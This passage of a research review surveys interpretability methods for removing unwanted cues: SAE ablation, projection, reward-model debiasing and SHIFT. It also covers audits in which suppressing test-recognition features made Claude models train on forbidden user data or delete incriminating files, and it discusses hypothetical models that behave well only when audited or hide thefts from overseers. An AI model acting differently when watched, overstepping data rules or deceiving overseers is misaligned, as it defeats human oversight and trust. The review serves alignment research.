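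The other experiment used 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The financial content of the model's answers scored 0.77 out of 5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, but it had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so a developer would have done better on both measures by not fine-tuning the model. The researchers had already classified every document's political lean, yet they report no run on a balanced sample, the obvious baseline.

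### Can training restore what the projection removed?

Later training can bring back a cue that a fixed projection has blocked. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran GRASP with a direction calculated from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. After one pass through the insecure code, 0.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 3.3% after two passes. They think the model found other directions in which to represent the persona. The version that used the weight change stayed at 0.0% even after three passes.

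*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies this problem in a two-layer linear model with a single spurious input. Once a projection has removed that input's direction from the hidden layer, the model can use the input again only if training encodes it along a different direction in that layer. One countermeasure is to recompute the projection during training, which resembles the repeated search in INLP.

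The SAE-based method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) looks for the features that cause emergent misalignment so that it can limit how much fine-tuning changes them. It starts by comparing a normal model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts and selecting the features whose average activations differ most. This requires a model that is already misaligned and prompts that reveal the misalignment, so somebody must know about the problem in advance.

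Changing the data may work as well as any of these methods. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment and concluded that mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked best. Models trained this way still learned harmless new tasks, but they gave incoherent answers more often than models trained with some of the alternatives. The added examples act as counterexamples, much as male nurses do in the profession task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't compare GRASP with this approach.

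### Formatting in reward models

A reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during its training, usually consists of a language model with a linear layer on top:

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector for the question and answer. This is the same calculation as in the profession probe, but the training data are pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If people tend to prefer long or well-formatted answers, the reward model can learn to use length or formatting where it should use correctness.

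In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make six reward models less sensitive to Markdown, a notation for bold text, headings and lists. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and a copy of each without the markup. They measured the difference in average activation between the two versions for every SAE feature in the first ten layers, then ablated the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences. The pairs served as labels for the cue, and no person judged which features to remove.

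The table shows the six models' average accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Method | Correct answer has better formatting | Same formatting | Incorrect answer has better formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten SAE features ablated | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

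Formatting changes the original models' accuracy by 41.9 points. Ablation reduces this difference to 29.5 points, so about 70% of the bias remains. Accuracy falls by only one point when the formatting is equal and rises by about half a point overall. Sun and colleagues also tried ablating up to 50 features on one model. The three accuracies moved closer together as the number grew, and overall accuracy was highest at 30 features, so ablating ten was a cautious choice.

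The selected features also depend on the sample. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten features were the same, but accuracy on the hardest comparisons rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2. Sun and colleagues call the results comparable from 100 pairs upwards, which overstates how similar they are. When they applied the features from one reward model to another, called Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hardest comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easiest ones, so the edited model now did worse when the correct answer had better formatting.

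Someone inspecting these features might not have recognised all of them. One responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, but its automatic description on Neuronpedia mentions software installation and usage instructions. Sun and colleagues first selected it with the pairs, then identified its role from the passages that activate it.

### Does the edit need an SAE?

Sun and colleagues argue that removing the bias requires sparse features, because the method in the last row of the table damaged the models so badly. But that method is a weak competitor, because it subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every answer, including answers with no formatting. If the rest of the model were linear, this would change both answers' scores by the same amount and wouldn't affect which scores higher. In a real model, it pushes plain answers into a region of activation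 space that the later layers have probably never processed.

Projecting out a direction removes only as much of it as an activation contains. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used projection to reduce biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer. For length, they took the average difference between final-layer activations for long and short correct answers and projected it out. In an older reward model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy over five models on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Like SteerRM, this method needs cue labels, but it doesn't need an SAE.

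A more direct comparison comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*. They trained an SAE-like network on differences between preferred and rejected answers, with extra supervision so that certain features would track attributes such as length, confidence or sycophancy. To reduce a reward model's use of an attribute, they edited its final weights:

w′ = w − λ ((w · C) / (C · C)) C

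where λ is the strength of the edit and C is a direction for the attribute. They tried two choices of C. One was the feature's own direction in the SAE, and the other was the covariance between the feature's activation and the reward model's activations, which includes everything in the activations that tends to change along with the attribute.

| Benchmark | Gain with the SAE direction | Gain with the covariance direction |
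|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 0.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 0.4 points | 15.7 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 0.6 points | 6.0 points |

Here the features were useful for detecting an attribute, but their directions were almost useless for removing its influence. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are better for discovering concepts than for acting on them. However, the network was trained with attribute labels, and the edit changes the final weights instead of the activations, so this isn't a test of ordinary SAE ablation.

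Combining edits for several attributes raised the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, compared with 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 for the better of two retraining methods. These benchmarks favour methods that weaken a model's stylistic preferences, because many of the comparisons set style against quality. On Arena-StyleConflict, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

### What happens to overall quality?

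A better test is to train a chatbot with the edited reward model. Liu and colleagues did this with two small models and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Lower scores for verbosity and sycophancy are better.

| Chatbot | Training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
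| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edit prevented most or all of the increase in verbosity without lowering quality. This is stronger evidence of practical value than the accuracy figures, although both chatbots used the same reward model.

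A simple length penalty can work better than intervening on neurons. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified neurons whose activations correlated with features such as length and bold text, and set them to their median values. This changed overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 68.0% to 68.6% for one reward model and from 71.3% to 71.2% for the other. A penalty of 0.001 points per character raised accuracy more, to 68.9% and 73.0% respectively.

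The length penalty looked worse when the reward models were used to choose training data for a chatbot. With the smaller reward model and Llama-3-8B, the chatbot won 50.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after the neuron edit and 40.2% after the length penalty. But on a measure that adjusts for answer length, the penalty scored higher, at 44.5% compared with 41.9% for the neuron edit. Which method is better depends partly on how much of the preference for long answers is a mistake.

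Length is often a legitimate sign of quality, so it is less clearly spurious than gender in the profession task. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods weakened the link between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy. On questions where people had good reason to prefer the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, suppressing one can shift the pressure to another. Fein and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models, which had become biased against long answers after training on data chosen to remove the opposite bias.

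Sycophancy was the hardest bias for them to remove. They took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Projecting out a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreement and correctness apparently overlap in the activations. An SAE might separate agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with a correct one, but in none of these studies did a person judge which features of a sycophantic reward model were irrelevant.

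SteerRM also doesn't test the equivalent of deleting gendered words, which would be to strip the Markdown from both answers before scoring them. Sun and colleagues already removed the markup to build their pairs. Stripping it before scoring would need no access to the model's activations and would remove all the notation.

### Gender in image generators

Text-to-image models have a similar bias. When a prompt names a job but not a gender, they tend to produce mostly men or mostly women. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, tried to reduce this bias in four versions of Stable Diffusion.

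They trained SAEs on the activations of each model's text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into vectors, using 257,478 biographies from Bias in Bios. For each profession they then averaged the feature activations separately for men and women, using the gender labels. The difference between the averages gives a direction

Δ = (average for men) − (average for women)

and the method adds W_dec (γΔ) to the activation for the job title, where W_dec is the SAE's decoder and γ is a small negative number. For professions without a stored direction, it uses a weighted average of the others.

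Wu and colleagues' method is fairly different from SHIFT because nobody inspects or selects individual features. The decoder is linear, so the edit for a known profession amounts to adding one fixed vector. An obvious baseline is the average difference between men and women in the original activations, which doesn't require an SAE, but Wu and colleagues compare their method only with three other debiasing methods.

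The bias score is the share of images that show a profession's more common gender, based on ten generated images for each of 83 professions. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit lowered this share from 85.18% to 83.49%, or from 707 to 693 of the 830 images. A perfectly fair generator would average about 62% rather than 50%, because ten coin flips rarely split evenly. The edit removed only about 7% of the excess over that baseline.

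The results for the other versions are mixed. Wu and colleagues say their method has the lowest skew on every model they compare, but on Stable Diffusion 2.1 its skew was 82.53%, against 76.57% for a method that edits the prompt's representation. However, the prompt-representation method more often produced the wrong gender when the prompt specified one. On SDXL, the largest model, the SAE edit reduced the skew by more than six points, but a standard measure of image quality and variety fell from 13.79 to 10.25.

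For a model that classifies images instead of generating them, the closest evidence is still the CLIP experiment in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*.

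## Is debiasing a good model of removing unwanted cognition?

Marks and colleagues meant the profession classifier as a small-scale example of a problem that could arise with more capable AI systems. Samuel Marks explained the connection in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024), where he called SHIFT the strongest proof of concept so far for using interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs, to reduce existential risk from AI. He wrote that anyone with a year to make the release of a superintelligence safer through interpretability alone should spend it refining SHIFT.

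### Why behaviour may not be enough

Marks doubts that developers can rely on training to favour the highest-scoring models and on all of those models to behave well, because the score usually amounts to human approval. If people judge an AI system guarding a diamond by whether the diamond is visible on a camera, the system can score just as well by covering up a theft as by preventing one. Similarly, a coding model could write secure code when a close audit is likely and insert subtle backdoors when it isn't.

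Most oversight methods help people judge a model's outputs, for example by having models debate each other or by splitting the work into steps that people can check. Marks pessimistically assumes that even with this help, people can't tell a good model's outputs from a bad one's. They must then judge the computation that produced the outputs. He calls this cognition-based oversight.

One commenter pointed out that this assumption covers two different problems. The system that hides thefts is already doing something bad that nobody notices, while the coding model may have behaved perfectly so far. Marks replied that he mostly worries about unnoticed bad actions. Inspecting features could help people find these, though it wouldn't be conclusive by itself. If they found a suspicious feature for one camera, they would know where to look for tampering.

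To get a problem that researchers can test, Marks replaces the AI systems with two classifiers. The problem has three parts:

- a task described in words, which implies a full range of inputs D with correct answers
- a good classifier that performs this task, and a bad one that performs a related task
- an ambiguous part of D, on which both classifiers always give the same answer

Someone must decide which classifier is more accurate on all of D. They can use inputs from the ambiguous part, the classifiers' activations and any unlabelled text they have, but no labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree. Marks also describes a relaxed version that allows unlabelled examples on which they disagree. He presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the stricter version.

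### How the profession task fits the argument

| Part of the argument | Profession classifier | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intended aim | Recognise the profession | Do what the overseer wants |
| Unintended aim | Recognise the gender | Do what looks good to the overseer |
| Data on which the aims coincide | Ambiguous set | Situations the overseer can check |
| Data that separate them | Male nurses and female professors | Situations where a bad result looks good |
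| Human judgment | Which features are irrelevant to profession | Which features are irrelevant to what the overseer wants |
| Final test | Balanced set | Nothing comparable |

The experiment has one classifier to repair instead of two to compare. Marks considers this a small difference and expects the task to be harder without a good classifier for reference. With two classifiers, he would choose the one with fewer suspicious features.

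The experiment does include a good classifier, the oracle, but it doesn't behave identically to the biased one. Their accuracies on Pythia-70M imply that they disagree on between 6.9% and 8.3% of the stereotypical biographies, and the biased classifier is usually right when they do. Similarly, an AI system that aims for approval might get more of it than one that aims to do good work, in which case training would favour the bad system.

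### A known cue without data that isolates it

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows the cue in advance. But in a 2025 comment on a progress update from Google DeepMind, Marks said he wasn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation. He was impressed that people who already know about the cue can remove it without labelled data that isolates it. He attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

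This narrower claim fits the experiment better because the inspectors knew the cue. Although word deletion worked, Marks maintains that interpretability could still solve a problem that almost no other technique can address.

Another participant asked whether the problem would arise if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. It wouldn't with gender, because a developer who knows the cue can look for male nurses. It is harder to collect answers that look right to the best available judge but are wrong. Experts can find some by checking work that less skilled people approved, but this stops working once the AI system knows more than the experts.

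### Can a person recognise the unwanted aim?

Gender is easy to find in a list of features because single words reveal it. Marks's example of a harder case comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to make a model's output reflect the information it has instead of what people would believe. The good classifier labels statements by a very capable model's best estimate of whether they are true, while the bad one labels them by whether a smart person would think they are true. Both give the same labels to statements that people can check, such as "Paris is the capital of France".

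He expects the search for influential features to go mostly fine here, but he expects interpreting them "to completely fail". A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be active on the same checkable statements, so the passages that activate them would look alike. The features differ on statements that people can't judge reliably, such as the claim that no input to a complicated program produces a harmful result. The inspector doesn't know the right answer either, so inspecting features would be as hard as judging the outputs.

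There are some partial replies. A commenter suggested that a feature for how smart the questioner is would be suspicious if it affected which answer the classifier gave, rather than how it phrased the answer. Marks hopes that people could interpret a feature by its role in larger circuits, although he describes the circuit catalogue in the SHIFT paper as "pretty slapdash". He also suggests concentrating on problems where the unwanted computation is conspicuous. For example, a classifier must always depend on its representation of the camera to predict whether the diamond appears on camera, but it need not do so to predict whether the diamond is safe.

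The camera example is more promising than the one about truth, but it isn't as simple as the gender example, because a good classifier may also use the camera, which is good evidence when nobody has tampered with it. The inspector would have to find out how the classifier uses the camera feature, not just that it does.

Open-ended tasks also make relevance harder to define. People can easily agree that "she" is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. But an assistant that represents what would please the user might use that representation to flatter them or to choose a suitable tone. The inspector would have to decide which uses are acceptable, and ablation removes the feature from every use, including the acceptable ones.

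### Can ablation remove an aim from a whole model?

In the profession experiment, training changed only a linear probe on a frozen language model, so the gender features existed before training began. For Pythia-70M, the probe consists of 512 weights and a constant. Training an AI system on human ratings, however, can change every layer. It could create new directions that an SAE trained earlier doesn't represent, or spread an aim across computations that look harmless individually.

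Developers can train SAEs on the finished model, and they can also block selected directions while the whole model trains, as concept ablation fine-tuning shows. A 2025 Google DeepMind progress update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives some idea of how much a suitable SAE helps. They trained probes on a chat model, Gemma 2 9B IT, to detect requests with harmful intent, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

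An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new data. A probe limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

Marks objected that this doesn't test the use of interpretability he believes in, because nobody used an understanding of the features to accept or reject them. He also argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a sparse probe generalise better. This is a good defence of SHIFT against the sparse-probe results, but it doesn't address another result from the same experiment. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these also did significantly worse on the new data than probes on the full activations, so the SAE error apparently contained useful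 information about harmful intent.

SHIFT would not remove an unwanted aim contained in the SAE's reconstruction error. In his 2024 post, Marks assumes for the sake of argument that SAEs capture all the important computation, though he calls this unrealistic. In a later comment, he argues instead that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. It was useful for removing gender from a probe. But accuracy on most inputs isn't enough for a system that causes serious harm in rare situations.

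### Suppressing test recognition in Claude

The nearest evidence from a deployed AI system comes from pre-release audits. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an investigation into whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Many of the tests were artificial scenarios in which the model could benefit from misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get the same results as one that always behaves well.

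Anthropic chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition:

- Four SAE features had become more active on these tests during training. Their labels include "Fake or suspicious content" and "Rationalism and AI safety".
- Six more SAE features came from less systematic searches, for example among features active when the model said it was in a test.
- Four directions were differences between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

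Anthropic then inhibited one direction at a time at every token:

x′ = x − s v

Here v is the direction and s is a fixed strength. Unlike ablation, inhibition changes the activations even where a feature is inactive, so it can push them to values the model never normally produces. The researchers chose s by hand, aiming for large effects without obvious damage to the text.

| Test | Prompts | Mentioned a test before inhibition | Misaligned before | Highest misaligned rate after | Previous model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
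|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct | 100 | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 50 | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | not stated | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

In the misconduct test, every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or did not raise it at all. Ten random SAE features caused no misaligned actions, which suggests that the content of the directions mattered. However, this control is incomplete because the random features matched the strength of the chosen SAE features but not that of the directions from prompt pairs.

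The model's behaviour also changed in longer simulated conversations. When Anthropic inhibited "Fake or suspicious content" in one of them, the model went ahead and trained on user data marked "do not use", while writing that this violated the policy. Without the inhibition, it refused. In most cases of new misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and Anthropic did not see it pursue misaligned goals unprompted.

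Anthropic considers two less interesting explanations. The first is that the inhibition may have impaired the model's reasoning, since in one example the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for this kind of misconduct. The second is that some directions may combine test recognition with ethics. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the passages that activate the features seem to be about good behaviour, though this argument is weaker for a feature labelled "Rationalism and AI safety".

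The features also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, without any inhibition. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four features that had grown during training were only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned.

In SHIFT's terms, test recognition is the cue and the safety tests are the ambiguous set, because every scenario in them is a test. Anthropic used the inhibition to measure how the model behaves without the cue, whereas SHIFT would go on to retrain the model with the cue suppressed. Anthropic also had no equivalent of the balanced set. Nobody knows how the model would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real, so the inhibited behaviour can't be checked against it. The 8–9% misconduct rate is the highest among 14 directions at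 a strength chosen for its effect, so it shouldn't be read as the model's true rate.

### Later audits and models with hidden goals

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi quotes Anthropic's findings from a similar experiment on that model. Inhibition modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and otherwise had limited effects. Anthropic says that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real situations than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second interpretation is right, an inspector who rejected the feature as irrelevant would remove something useful.

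Zvi also reports that inhibition made the model mention being in a test less often but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of the test. This resembles the leakage problem in debiasing.

During some unwanted behaviour, features that a person can recognise are active. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an episode in which an early version of the model used a technical trick that it called "sneaky". Features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active at the time. But these features describe the exploit, which a person reading the output could also have noticed. They are weaker evidence that an inspector could recognise an aim that has no visible effect yet.

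Researchers have also trained models to have hidden goals and asked colleagues who didn't know the goals to find them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. Marks, who worked on that experiment, acknowledges that searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative. Removing a hidden goal is a further step that the experiment didn't test.

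### Why Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research

Smith and colleagues decided in 2025 to give basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of their probe results. They also cited other teams' negative results on steering models and making them forget topics, and known faults such as feature absorption. The few successes against good alternatives mostly came from niche or contrived settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were as large an advance as researchers had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs outperform the alternatives.

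They still found SAEs useful for debugging. Sparse probes revealed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, including brackets at the end, which a classifier could have used as a cue. This supports using SAEs to discover cues, a use that Marks values less. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs can identify spurious correlations about as well.

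By December 2025, Google DeepMind was recommending SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, and purpose-built datasets for studying anything already identified. Marks holds nearly the opposite view, that interpretability is most valuable for known problems for which nobody can build the dataset. They agree about test recognition, because Google DeepMind thinks it is very difficult to create sufficiently realistic data for that problem, at least in the long term.

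Even there, SAEs may not be necessary. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit came from a single pair of prompts. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the SAE features and the prompt directions had different strengths. It still points to a practical problem for SHIFT, since people who can name an unwanted concept can often write two sentences that differ in it. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage with a concept that people can recognise in a feature but can't easily put into a prompt.

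### What would settle the question?

Researchers also disagree about whether evidence from activations could convince anyone. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* supports Marks's premise that testing a model's behaviour won't show whether it is scheming. But Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour. Suspicious internal reasoning would count if it also predicted what the model does. An experiment on the analogy should therefore end with a behavioural test that the inspectors never see.

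Researchers could build such an experiment from pairs of models with known aims:

1. Fine-tune two copies of a language model, changing all their layers. Train one to do a task correctly and the other to produce whatever a limited overseer would approve. Choose a task where no word list or probe on the embeddings can distinguish the two aims.
2. Confirm that the two models behave alike on everything the overseer can check, and lock away the cases where they differ.
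3. Give inspectors the checkable data and SAEs trained on the finished models. Tell half of the inspectors what the unwanted aim might be and tell the others only the intended task.
4. Ask them which model is bad, then ablate the features they reject in it and retrain it on the checkable data.
5. Test the repaired model on the locked cases.

The experiment needs many pairs of models, because guessing gives the right answer half of the time. An inspector who guessed on ten pairs would have a 1.1% chance of getting nine or more right. Comparing the two groups of inspectors would show whether SHIFT can find an unknown aim or only remove a known one.

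The repaired models should be compared with models repaired by simpler means, such as using a direction from one pair of prompts or ablating random features from the same list. If inspectors identified the bad model but ablation didn't fix its behaviour on the locked cases, SHIFT would be useful for diagnosis, but debiasing would be a misleading model of removing unwanted cognition.

Part of the material already exists in Redwood Research's Measurement Tampering Detection Benchmark, which Marks recommends. It has four datasets, including one about a diamond in a vault. It provides trusted examples, where the measurements are correct, and unlabelled examples, where the measurements may have been tampered with. To match SHIFT's stricter rules, researchers would have to keep the unlabelled examples hidden until the final test.
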